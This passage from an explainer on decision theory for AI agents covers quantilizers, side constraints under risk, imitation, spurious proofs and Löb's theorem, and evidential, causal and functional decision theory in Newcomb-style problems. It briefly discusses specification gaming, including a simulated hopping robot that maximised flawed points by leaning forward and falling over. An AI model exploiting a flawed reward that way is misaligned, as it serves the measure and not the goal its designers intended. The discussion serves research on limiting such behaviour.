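Quantilizers also get as much expected utility as this limit allows. If another strategy made one action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, all the hidden harm might lie in that action, and the strategy would then break the limit. So every action has a maximum probability of D(a)/q, and a strategy gets the most expected utility by giving the best actions their maximum until the total reaches 1, as a quantilizer does.

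This guarantee is relative. The 0.1-quantilizer in the table does worse than plain imitation, because ten times a modest harm can be a large one. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. A typical treasurer would have a one-in-a-million chance of making false appeals three years running, but a treasurer who used a fresh 0.1-quantilizer every year would have a one-in-a-thousand chance. If three in a row would ruin the club, its risk of ruin would be a thousand times higher.

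*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey 2019) considers estimates that also leave out benefits. Suppose the false appeal has a hidden cost of 1,500 and each cake stall has a hidden benefit of 100, perhaps because it attracts new members. For a typical treasurer these cancel out, since 1% of 1,500 and 15% of 100 are both 15. But a 0.1-quantilizer never holds a cake stall, so it loses the benefit and has an expected hidden cost of 150. Carey proved that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when hidden benefits are limited but hidden harms may not be. When only the harms are limited, either maximising or imitating gives a better guarantee. When neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

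Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scoring. In one, a hopping robot got points for leaning forward, and a program trained to maximise those points leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including video pinball, the only task with a theoretical guarantee. A likely reason is that the programs had only a sample of human play to learn from and copied it imperfectly.

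Researchers disagree about how useful limits on optimisation would be in more capable systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that satisficers and quantilizers won't be worth using, because weaker optimisation makes a system worse at everything. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a flawed reward will cause a catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information. It also argues that an agent that stays close to a base distribution can still improve on present performance.

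A quantilizer uses forecasts to rank actions, but by design it doesn't always take the best one. Its choices depend on how common an action is as well as on the outcome. If two plans had identical results but treasurers hardly ever chose one of them, a quantilizer would hardly ever choose that one either.

### Crossing out what is forbidden

A treasurer who refuses to lie will rule out the false appeal and choose the best remaining plan, the grant application. Philosophers call a ban like this a side constraint. Lazar explains in *Duty and Doubt* that people who accept side constraints attend first to their own wrongdoing, as in the case of Abe's promise. The treasurer uses forecasts to choose among the other plans but rejects the false appeal because it is a lie, so outcomes are no longer the only things that have value.

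It is harder to apply a constraint when nobody knows whether an act would break it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines Gary, who has an absolute duty not to kill and is late for work. Almost any drive might kill someone, so how likely must a death be before the duty forbids him to drive? Barrington lists five things a good answer must do, most of them illustrated by a different car:

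- Forbid large risks, whatever the benefits. Gary must not drive a very unsafe car.
- Allow small risks for the sake of benefits. He may drive a well-maintained car.
- Treat worse violations as worse. He should avoid a car that is just as unlikely to crash but would set off the world's nuclear weapons if it did.
- Prefer smaller risks. If a self-driving car is even safer at no extra cost, he should take it.
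- Put higher duties before lower ones. Gary may not kill to save lives, but saving a life still matters more than saving a dollar.

Treating killing as infinitely bad does not solve the problem, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. The safe car and the unsafe one come out equally bad, and staying at home is no better if there is any chance of killing someone there.

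Gary could avoid this by treating very small probabilities as zero. He could then drive the safe car. But he would ignore the chance of a crash in all three cars, so he would see no reason to prefer the self-driving one or even to avoid the nuclear one.

What he ignored would also depend on how he divided up the possibilities. Barrington describes two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who want to test identical missiles. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray and killing civilians, and both commanders ignore any possibility below 0.3%. If Boris's missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 people inside, so he must not fire. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other. Each building has a 0.2% chance of being hit, so she ignores both possibilities and fires.

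Another approach is to rank duties first and use benefits only to break ties. Gary must then always choose the option with the smallest risk of killing someone, so he stays at home until he starves.

A huge but finite penalty for killing has a different problem, which is that a large enough benefit will outweigh it unless benefits have a ceiling. If the penalty is 10 million and the ceiling is 1,000, no benefit can justify more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing someone. This deals with the first four cars. But the value of saving lives then needs a ceiling too, or saving enough of them would justify killing. Suppose the first life saved is worth 1 million and the ceiling is 5 million. If Gary's work is already going to save five million lives, one more is worth less than 1, so he should prefer to save a dollar, which is worth 1.

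Barrington's own proposal, Filtered Maximization, works in two stages. Gary first considers only his duties and discards every option whose expected duty value is below −1,000. If a killing counts as −10 million, he discards any option with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing one person. He then takes the remaining option with the highest expected value overall, still counting each option's remaining risk against it. If there is more than one rank of duty, he repeats the first stage for each rank. Barrington leaves open what Gary should do if every option is discarded.

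No utility function reproduces these choices, because they break the axiom of Independence, which requires that someone who prefers one option to another still prefers it when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option. Suppose a trip has a benefit of 5,000 and a 1-in-5,000 chance of killing someone. Its expected duty value is −2,000, so Gary stays at home. A ticket would give him a one-in-ten chance of being sent on the trip and otherwise leave him at home. Its expected duty value is −200 and its expected benefit is 500, so he accepts it. Someone who maximised expected utility and preferred staying at home to the trip would also refuse the ticket.

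Unlike the treasurer who won't lie, Gary filters his options by an outcome, someone's death, using his own forecast of how likely it is. But he lacks a single scale on which the option he takes is always the best.

Thresholds for risk raise a further question about combining acts. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagined a skier who is about to kill ten people by starting an avalanche. We can stop the skier only by shooting, but the skier may be innocent, with no intention of killing anyone. Suppose we may shoot if the chance that a skier is innocent is below 5%, and there are two skiers, each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent. We may shoot either one, but if we shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is almost 8%. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008) that the constraint against killing innocent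 people protects individuals and not groups, so the 8% doesn't matter if neither skier's own chance of being innocent is above the limit.

Some AI systems also use filters of this kind. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) describes a method that keeps a language model's safety score above a threshold instead of maximising it, because maximising it could make the model's answers overcautious and its reasoning worse.

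### Rules adopted for their results

Someone may also adopt a constraint for its consequences. Suppose the club's committee knows that donors will discover a false appeal, reducing its value by 500, and that treasurers always forget this. The committee bans false appeals because treasurers will then choose the grant application, worth 75, instead of a plan with a false appeal that is really worth −400.

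That doesn't make every treasurer who obeys the ban a consequentialist. One treasurer may obey because the committee's rules have led to better results than treasurers' own estimates. For this treasurer, obeying has the best expected results, and evidence that the ban had started to do harm would be a reason to drop it. Another may obey whatever the ban leads to, and in that case only the committee has chosen based on consequences.

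### Doing what somebody else would do

An imitator ignores the expected utilities in the table and uses only the last column. It may sample from that column, holding a raffle 20% of the time, or pick the likeliest plan, in which case the raffle and the jumble sale are tied. Either way, it forecasts what a treasurer would do rather than what a plan would achieve.

Now suppose it imitates one particular treasurer, who never lies but otherwise compares plans carefully and picks the best. It will apply for the grant. If the treasurer hears that the grant fund has closed, the imitator has to switch to the auction to stay accurate. It might have memorised that case, but to handle news nobody planned for, it needs some way of working out what the treasurer would conclude, including how much each plan would raise and which result the treasurer would like best. This is why Arbital argues that an AI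 system imitating a human consequentialist must represent consequentialism somewhere inside itself. This claim seems too strong only for an imitator that could use a lookup table like the mouse's because it deals with just a few familiar situations.

A quantilizer can inherit this reasoning too, if its base distribution comes from an imitator. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a language model on human writing, giving it a description of a good person who wants to do the task, and using its outputs as the base distribution. If the model predicts one particular person very well, the quantilizer may have little to choose from. Suppose the model assigns a 99.9% probability to a treasurer holding a raffle. Then a 0.1-quantilizer will hold a raffle at least 99% of the time, however much better the other plans are.

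A perfect imitator of a maximiser would make all the same choices, so its behaviour would meet all three requirements even though its own rule is only to match the person. But if the imitator knows something the person doesn't, it may choose differently from a maximiser with the same knowledge. Suppose the grant fund has closed and only the imitator has heard. It would still send off the application, because the treasurer would, whereas a system choosing plans to pay for the roof would hold the auction.

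## Can an agent weigh its options if it already knows what it will do?

The walker with the umbrella compares two actions but performs only one. To score the other, the walker has to work out what would follow from an action they never take. That gets harder if the walker already knows which one they will take.

Suppose the walker is certain to take the umbrella. By the usual definition, the probability of a soaking given that the walker leaves it at home is

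P(wet given leave) = P(wet and leave) / P(leave)

Both numbers on the right are 0, and 0/0 is undefined. The expected utility of leaving the umbrella is therefore also undefined, so the agent can't compare it with the 5 for taking the umbrella.

The walker could instead use sentences like "if I leave the umbrella, I'll get wet". The simplest reading of "if" in logic is the material conditional, on which "if A, then B" means only that A is false or B is true. When A is false, the sentence is true whatever B is. So if the walker takes the umbrella, "if I leave the umbrella, I'll get wet" is true, but so is "if I leave the umbrella, I'll win the lottery".

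### Bob's shower

In *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, Bonanno (2020) argues that material conditionals can adequately model choice, on one condition. In his example, Bob wants a hot shower in a foreign hotel. The right-hand tap is marked "c" and the left-hand tap is unmarked. Bob assumes "c" stands for "cold", but he is in Italy, where it stands for *caldo*, "hot".

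Bonanno describes Bob's beliefs by listing the possible worlds Bob can't rule out. Each world specifies how the taps are plumbed, what Bob does and what comes out of the tap. Bob considers two worlds possible. In one he turns on the left tap and gets hot water, and in the other he turns on the right tap and gets cold.

Bob believes a sentence if it is true in both worlds. He believes "If I turn on the left tap, I'll get hot water" because it is true in the world where he turns on the left tap and automatically true in the other, where he doesn't. He doesn't believe "If I turn on the left tap, I'll get cold water" because it is false in the first world. So Bob has sensible, though mistaken, beliefs about both taps, and he turns on the left.

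For every action open to him, Bob must consider at least one world possible in which he performs it. If he were certain of turning on the left tap, only one world would remain. He would then believe both that the right tap would give cold water and that it would give hot.

Bonanno thinks the condition suits people who are still deliberating, since they haven't yet settled what to do. It means that Bob can't know in advance that he will choose rationally, because that would tell him which tap he was going to turn on. Bonanno doesn't claim that Bob himself thinks in material conditionals, only that a model of his choice needs nothing more complicated. (Which conditionals express the *effects* of an action is a further dispute.)

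### Five dollars or ten

Bonanno can assume that Bob's choice is open. But an agent that knows enough about itself may be able to work out what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this problem using a program that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and whose only goal is money. Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out this kind of failure, according to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*.

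The program can read its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whatever the program takes. It looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take five, I get x, and if I take ten, I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes five. If it runs out of time, it takes ten.

If the program searches for long enough for such a proof, it always finds one and takes five, even though it seems obvious that none exists and that the program will take ten.

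The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can prove things about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. The system can therefore prove this conditional only for sentences it can already prove, which is surprising because one might expect a reliable system to prove it for every sentence.

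Let S be the sentence "if the program takes five, it gets 5, and if it takes ten, it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof that the program can find.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the program takes five.
3. The world pays out 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The program doesn't take ten, so the second half of S is true as well, because it is a material conditional with a false antecedent.
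5. So if S has a proof, S is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the program and its world, so the formal system can carry it out too.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S.
7. The program finds the proof and takes five.

(Strictly, a program with a time limit needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.)

The program never proves anything false. The statement "if the program takes ten, it gets nothing" is true only because the program doesn't take ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't correct the error, because the program makes the statement true by acting on the proof.

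They admit to cheating slightly. The program takes five because it is written to take five when it finds a proof and ten when it doesn't. A program that looked for proofs about both bills, shortest first, would take ten here, because it is very easy to prove that ten pays 10. But if the world worked the same way and was harder to predict, the shortest proof could again be spurious.

### Playing chicken

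Vladimir Nesov worked out a repair in 2011, which he summed up as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds it into a program with three steps:

1. If there is a proof that the program won't take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each action such that there is a proof of "if I take this action, I get this payoff".
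3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev gives the program an imaginary device that determines whether any sentence has a proof, so the program needs no time limit. The program's first step is called "playing chicken with the universe."

This helps with the two bills, assuming that the formal system proves only true sentences. If the system proved that the program wouldn't take ten, the program would immediately take ten, and the system would have proved something false. So there is no such proof. Suppose the system proved "if I take ten, I get 0". It can also prove "if I take ten, I get 10" from the code of the world. The program can't get both amounts, so together these would prove that it doesn't take ten, which we've just seen the system can't prove. The only payoff the system can prove for ten is therefore 10. In the same way, the only payoff it can prove for five is 5, so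 the program takes ten.

We can work this out because we assume the system is reliable, which the system can't prove about itself. If the program could prove that it would take ten, it could also prove that it wouldn't take five, and the first step would then make it take five.

One of the program's two conditionals, "if I take five, I get 5", still has a false antecedent, but the program can't prove which one. Nesov explains in *Controlling Constant Programs* that this is why an agent's options can all look like consistent possibilities to it, even though only one is compatible with its code.

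In *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014), Benson-Tilsen studies programs that check the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. Suppose such a program checks a payoff of 0 first for taking ten and a payoff of 5 first for taking five. If it could prove that it wouldn't take ten, it would record 0 for ten and take five. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that it won't take ten, so it takes five. If the program instead checks the highest possible payoff first for every action, it would record that payoff for any action it could prove it wouldn't take. Benson-Tilsen proves that this optimistic order, which works much like playing chicken, is the only one that guarantees the best result when we know only the actions and possible payoffs in advance.

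Benson-Tilsen isn't fully satisfied with the repair, because the program seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge and might delete the first step if it could. The step is also odd for a consequentialist, because it ignores what an action leads to. If the program proved that it would never set fire to the house, it would have to set fire to the house. This does no harm if the formal system is reliable, because the program never finds such a proof, but it could be disastrous if the system is unreliable.

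### A cosmic ray and a security guard

Real agents are rarely certain of what they will do. If an agent gives an action any positive probability, however small, it can evaluate that action without dividing by zero, but the answer may still be useless.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It might go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane, and many other things would go wrong. The agent therefore expects going right to turn out badly, so it goes left.

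The same thing can happen with the two bills. Suppose a robot takes the $10 bill only when its circuits are damaged, and in 90% of those cases it drops the money. Given that it takes the $10 bill, it expects $1 on average. It prefers $5, so it keeps taking the $5 bill, and its estimate stays accurate.

One remedy is to make the agent occasionally try every action at random. It will then learn that a working robot that takes ten gets $10. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* compares this to playing chicken, since both stop the agent from ruling out an action completely. The agent must not be able to predict when it will experiment, or it may treat those occasions as special and learn nothing about what its actions do the rest of the time.

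Random trials can mislead an agent too. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, where the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. An applicant who steals only on rare, random occasions may get the job, because the interviewer can't foresee the theft or regards it as a freak event. An applicant who steals routinely won't be hired. So the applicant can learn little from a random theft about what would happen if they decided to be a thief.

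### Footprints and cheese

Nesov also used the idea of an unknown action to suggest what makes an action consequentialist. When discussing the blue-minimising robot, he had said that a consequentialist's decisions are controlled by how the future depends on them. Later in 2011 he made this more precise. Let A be an action, O an outcome, and F the way O depends on A. If F explains A, so that someone could predict A from F, then A is a decision made for the sake of O.

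In the mouse's case, O is getting the cheese, and F assigns a 70% chance of cheese to going right and a 30% chance to going left. Anyone who knows this can predict that the mouse will go right. If the cheese moves, F changes and so does the prediction.

The mouse's footprints also depend on which way it goes, and they match its direction perfectly, while the cheese doesn't. But going right leaves footprints on the right wherever the cheese is. This dependence is the same for a mouse that goes right and a mouse that goes left, so it can't explain why this one went right. For Nesov, the action has to fit the way the outcome depends on it, not just the outcome itself.

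This also rules out the action itself as the goal. "If the mouse goes right, it goes right" is true of every mouse, so it doesn't explain why a mouse goes right. The same reasoning counts against the made-up utility function that gives the habitual walker 1 for always taking an umbrella. Taking an umbrella leads to having taken one in any weather and for any walker, so this can't explain the habit. Several outcomes may each partly explain an action, and Nesov proposed that the more an outcome's dependence on the action explains that action, the stronger the case for calling the outcome a goal.

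He added that both the action and the dependence must remain potentially unknown to whoever is reasoning about them, a condition he called the confusing part. If we take it as given that the mouse goes right, then "if it goes left, it gets the cheese" and "if it goes left, it gets nothing" are both true as material conditionals. We can then attach any dependence we like to the action, and none explains the action better than any other.

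Kenton and colleagues test for something very similar when they change the ice or the location of the cheese and watch whether the mouse's policy changes. Their method has the advantage that an experimenter can follow it. Nesov gave no way to measure how much a dependence explains, or to tell when one is too simple to explain anything. He presented the idea as a summary of his notes, said it might turn out to be stupid, and planned two essays on it. He later reported that he had mostly drafted the first essay and that it was no good.

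### Bets on oneself

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether people can predict a choice while they are making it. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. On the weak thesis, people who are choosing can't give any of their options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, they can't give their options any probabilities at all.

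Bonanno's condition and the division by zero support something like the weak thesis but not the strong one, since a walker who is 90% sure of taking the umbrella can still divide by the 10% probability of leaving it behind.

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend the strong thesis. Levi's argument in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) uses bets. Suppose someone choosing between the two bills can also buy a bet that pays a dollar if they take ten. They already want to take ten, so they can pay up to a dollar for the bet without losing money. If the fair price of a bet measures a probability, they must be certain that they will take ten. But Levi also holds that an action someone is certain not to perform isn't an option for them, so ten is their only option. The same would happen in every choice, and a theory of rational choice would never have bad options to reject. To avoid this,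 Levi concludes that people shouldn't assign probabilities to the actions they are choosing between while deliberating.

Rabinowicz objects that someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow car may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but won't accelerate if unsure of changing lanes. Likewise, a person who isn't sure of taking the ten-dollar bill shouldn't pay a full dollar for the bet. Levi replies that the person controls both the bet and the choice of bill, and so can't be unsure which bill they will take.

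Rabinowicz's better point is that offering people a bet on what they will do gives them a new reason to do it. This makes the bet useless for measuring how confident they were, but it doesn't show that they had no degree of confidence. He also describes a deal that avoids the problem. Suppose someone is 60% sure that they will go to a party. They agree on a price for a bet that pays a dollar if they go, and let the other side decide who buys it and who sells it. At 60 cents, neither role has an expected loss. At 50 cents, they would lose 10 cents on average if they had to sell. As long as they have no idea which role they will get, the deal gives them no reason to go or to stay at home. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little about which role they will get.

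Spohn argues more simply that these probabilities have no use. The formula partly supports him, because it contains the probability of an outcome if the agent performs an action, but not the probability of the action itself. Levi agrees, and calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Rabinowicz answers that being useless is no reason to delete them, and that they can save time. For example, a treasurer who almost certainly won't choose a concert needn't spend an evening planning one.

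The strong thesis also leaves strange gaps in an agent's credences. In Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether his wife will worry either.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think such gaps in credence are normal. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it, but she found new evidence at lunch and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75% sure, but she has no new figure yet. Someone deliberating about what to do is in much the same position. One could also say that she still has her old credence but is reviewing it, and Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about what to call a credence.

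Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, argues that agents need beliefs about their own choices. On his view, these beliefs don't help justify an action, but they help bring it about, because an agent's belief about what it will decide tends to be self-fulfilling.

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) uses an example to separate justifying from predicting. Neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain that can control your thoughts. They tell you that they will use it to make you go for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them. Your view about your future rests on evidence of what is likely. Someone who *decides* to go for a walk also has a view about their future, but it rests on their reasons for going.

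People offered five dollars or ten usually know that they will take the ten, yet they choose it without trouble. When asked what would happen if they took the five, they might say, as Demski and Garrabrant suggest, "I'd have to be blind!" This prediction is strange but harmless, since they expect to take the ten only because it is more money. By contrast, the program that takes the five calculates that the ten is worth nothing only because it won't take it.

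## Must an effect be something the action causes?

In the umbrella example, it doesn't matter whether the "if" in P(o if a) means that the action causes the outcome or only that it is evidence for it. But some actions are evidence of things they don't cause. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

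*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent stands in front of two boxes. The open box contains $1,000, and the closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already guessed what the agent will do. She put the million in the closed box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone, and then she left.

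| | She expected one box | She expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Assume a dollar is worth one unit of utility. If the agent takes only the closed box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled it, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If the agent takes both boxes, there is only a 1% chance that the closed box is full, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, which makes taking only the closed box look far better.

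But the predictor has gone, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the closed box. If p is the agent's credence that the box is full, taking only the closed box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

The two calculations disagree even if the predictor is much less accurate than this. The first favours taking one box whenever she is right more than 50.05% of the time.

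The second calculation compares the options one column at a time, which doesn't always work. crazy88's FAQ gives the example of someone wondering whether to steal a coat. If the police are going to charge them, they would rather be in jail with a coat than without one, and if not, they would rather be free with a coat than without one. Stealing therefore looks better in both columns, but the argument fails because stealing makes a charge more likely. Comparing column by column works only if the columns don't depend on the choice, and people disagree about Newcomb's problem because they disagree about whether the prediction depends on the choice.

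### Three readings of "if"

In evidential, causal and functional decision theory, the agent should take the action with the highest expected utility. The three theories differ only in their interpretation of P(o if a).

Evidential: a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Causal: a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

Functional: a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | do(D = a)) × U(o)

P(o | a) is an ordinary conditional probability. An evidential agent supposes it has learned that it takes action a and revises all its beliefs to fit, including its beliefs about the past.

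The "do" in the causal formula is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. A causal agent imagines setting its own action from outside. It works out what that action would cause, and leaves everything else as it was. (There are other ways to write the causal theory. The philosopher David Lewis made each state a complete hypothesis about which things depend causally on the agent's actions, so that the agent only needs the plain probability of each state. In Newcomb's problem this also leads to taking both boxes.)

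In the functional formula, D is the output of the agent's decision procedure, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a mathematical function. A functional agent imagines that this function gives a different answer and that everything depending on the answer changes too, including its own action and any accurate prediction of that action. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither calculator affects the other, but both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum.

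In Newcomb's problem, a functional agent calculates the same figures as an evidential one, $990,000 and $11,000. To tell them apart, we need a case where the action and the outcome are correlated for some other reason. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a gene that makes people like chewing gum and also makes them likely to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum itself gives a little protection against the abscesses.

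| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Doesn't have the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Suppose 95% of people who chew gum have the gene, and only 5% of other people do. Then about 85% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with about 15% of everyone else. An evidential agent who relies on these overall death rates will avoid gum. A causal agent will chew it, because gum can't give anyone the gene and helps whether or not they have it. A functional agent will chew it too. Whether the agent has the gene doesn't depend on any computation of what it will decide, so its genes would be the same if its decision procedure gave a different answer.

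| | Newcomb's problem | Chewing gum |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | avoids it |
| Causal | both boxes | chews it |
| Functional | one box | chews it |

Some philosophers think "causal" is the wrong name for the causal theory. Brian Hedden argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) that agents should ask what would happen if they acted, which is not always the same as what they would cause. Suppose two neighbours each shout a warning about a fire, and either shout alone would have woken the street. Each shout helps to cause the rescue, but neither neighbour needed to shout, given that the other did. An action can also *be* a good outcome instead of causing it, as when someone sings because they want to sing. Gallow replies in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the earliest versions of the causal theory were already about what would happen, which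 would make this mostly a dispute about the name.

### Good news and good results

The main complaint against evidential agents, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* states it, is that a good decision should aim to produce a good outcome and not just evidence of one. Lewis called the evidential approach "an irrational policy of managing the news". The person who gives up gum gets evidence that they are probably not a carrier, but giving it up doesn't change whether they are one, and they lose the protection.

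An evidential agent meets most of the requirements for a consequentialist choice. It values only outcomes, forecasts them, and takes the option with the highest score. But suppose gum *caused* the abscesses, and the death rates were still 85% and 15%. An agent that goes by these overall rates would avoid gum then too. It makes the same choice whether gum kills people or protects them, so it fails Kenton and colleagues' test.

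The philosopher Ellery Eells defended evidential agents against this kind of example with what is called the tickle defence. If the gene makes people chew gum, it presumably does so by giving them a craving. Someone who notices the craving already has evidence that they carry the gene, and chewing the gum adds no further evidence. They should therefore chew it for the protection.

This defence has an awkward result for anyone who likes the evidential theory because it recommends taking one box. An agent who knows its own beliefs and desires can already tell what the predictor probably expected, so its choice adds no further evidence and it should take both boxes. Eells accepted this result. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the defence works only for people who know their own minds very well, and a theory of rational choice should also work for people who don't.

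Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case where knowing your own mind doesn't help. A homeowner hears a rumour that the house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, who is honest but greedy, finds out whether the rumour is true. She writes a letter asking for $1,000, and sends it only if exactly one of these is true:

- there are no termites, and the owner will pay after reading the letter;
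- there are termites, and the owner won't pay.

The letter explains all this, so an owner who has received it can be certain that there are termites if and only if they refuse to pay. An evidential agent therefore pays, even if it knew all along that it would pay.

Suppose one house in ten has termites. Owners who would pay lose $1,000,000 when they have termites, in which case no letter comes, and $1,000 when they don't. Owners who would refuse lose the $1,000,000 just as often but never lose the $1,000. Being willing to pay therefore costs an extra $900 on average and doesn't get rid of any termites, so I don't see how the payment is good for the house. Causal and functional agents both refuse to pay.

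Evidentialists have their own examples in which causal agents seem to give up money needlessly. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy has written a proposition on a slip of paper and offers Suzie a choice of two bets on whether it is true.

| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 leaves Suzie $9 better off than Bet 2 whether the proposition on the slip is true or false. Suppose the proposition is "The past has already determined that Suzie will take Bet 2". If she takes Bet 2, it is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, it is false and she loses $1. A causal agent treats the past as fixed, so it takes Bet 1 and is certain to lose. An evidentialist can fairly ask why that sure loss shouldn't count as a consequence of taking Bet 1.

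In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment holds that Newcomb's problem supports the causal theory, that examples like Suzie's support the evidential theory, and that we need a new theory to get the right answer in all of these cases.

### Control over a prediction already made

The obvious objection to functional agents is that they seem to believe they can control the past. They count the prediction among the effects of their choice, although the predictor made it before they chose.

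Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a functional agent can know that no signal travels back to the predictor. It only refuses to imagine its decision procedure giving a different answer while an accurate prediction of that answer stays the same. They add that if the laws of physics determine what an agent will do, a causal agent that compares two actions is also imagining something that can't happen. So if it makes sense to say that a causal agent controls its action, it should also make sense to say that a functional agent controls the output of its decision procedure.

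This reply deals with the charge that functional agents are deluded, but it doesn't show that they are right. Both kinds of agent imagine something impossible, and we still need a reason to let the prediction change along with the action.

*Controlling Constant Programs* writes Newcomb's problem as a short computer program that uses the agent's decision twice, once to fill the closed box and once to pay out the money. An agent that considers only the second use will misjudge how much the program pays, because the first use affects the payout just as much. The predictor can run different code from the agent, as long as it always reaches the same answer. *Cheating Death in Damascus* similarly argues that if you have a twin who reasons identically and you control what your algorithm does, you also control what your twin's algorithm does, because they are the same algorithm.

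The argument is strongest when the predictor works through the agent's reasoning, and weaker when she guesses from something like a blush. A blush might reveal what someone is about to decide, or it might be common among people who tend to take one box, in which case it is more like the gene. A functional agent has to know which is true, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has a satisfactory method for finding out. Pearl showed how to discover what causes what by observation and experiment, but there is no equivalent for working out what would change if a mathematical function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

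They also argue that causal agents can misjudge their own prospects. In an old story, a man in Damascus meets Death, who is coming for him tomorrow. In their version, Death predicts perfectly and will be in whichever city the man chooses. The man values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo would cost him $1,000. He should stay, since he will die either way.

A causal agent can't settle on a city. If it expects to stay in Damascus, it believes Death will be there, so it wants to flee. If it expects to flee, it believes Death will be waiting where it flees to, so it wants to stay. However it decides, it treats Death's location as independent of its choice, and so acts as if the better city gave it at least a 50% chance of survival. Suppose it can pay a dollar for a truly random coin, whose tosses Death can't predict. Choosing a city by tossing the coin would give it a real 50% chance,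 but the agent turns the coin down because it calculates that it already has at least that chance.

The causal agent seems to go more wrong in Death in Damascus than in Newcomb's problem, where it misses out on a million dollars. After taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, it can correctly expect to leave with about $1,000. In Damascus, it believes it will die but chooses as if it might well live, so the probability P in its formula no longer matches what it expects to happen.

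### When the reasoning affects the reward

People who take one box usually end up rich, unlike most people who take both. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper imagined the one-boxers asking, "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" They answered that a predictor who rewards irrational people will make irrational people rich. James Joyce answered through a character called Rachel, who takes the $1,000. She admits she would be better off if she were the type to leave it, but she envies such people only for the full box they get to choose from, and she doesn't think they choose well.

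If the predictor rewards irrationality, Newcomb's problem isn't a fair test. Yudkowsky tries to say exactly what a fair test would be by looking at what determines the payoffs. In an *action-determined* problem, the payoffs depend on nothing about the agent except what it has actually done. In a *decision-determined* problem, they may also depend on what it is going to decide, but not on how it decides. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined. The predictor fills the box for anyone who is going to take only that one, whether they calculate, follow a hunch or go in alphabetical order. (Nozick's original version wasn't quite like this. His predictor left the box empty for people who were going to decide by tossing a coin.)

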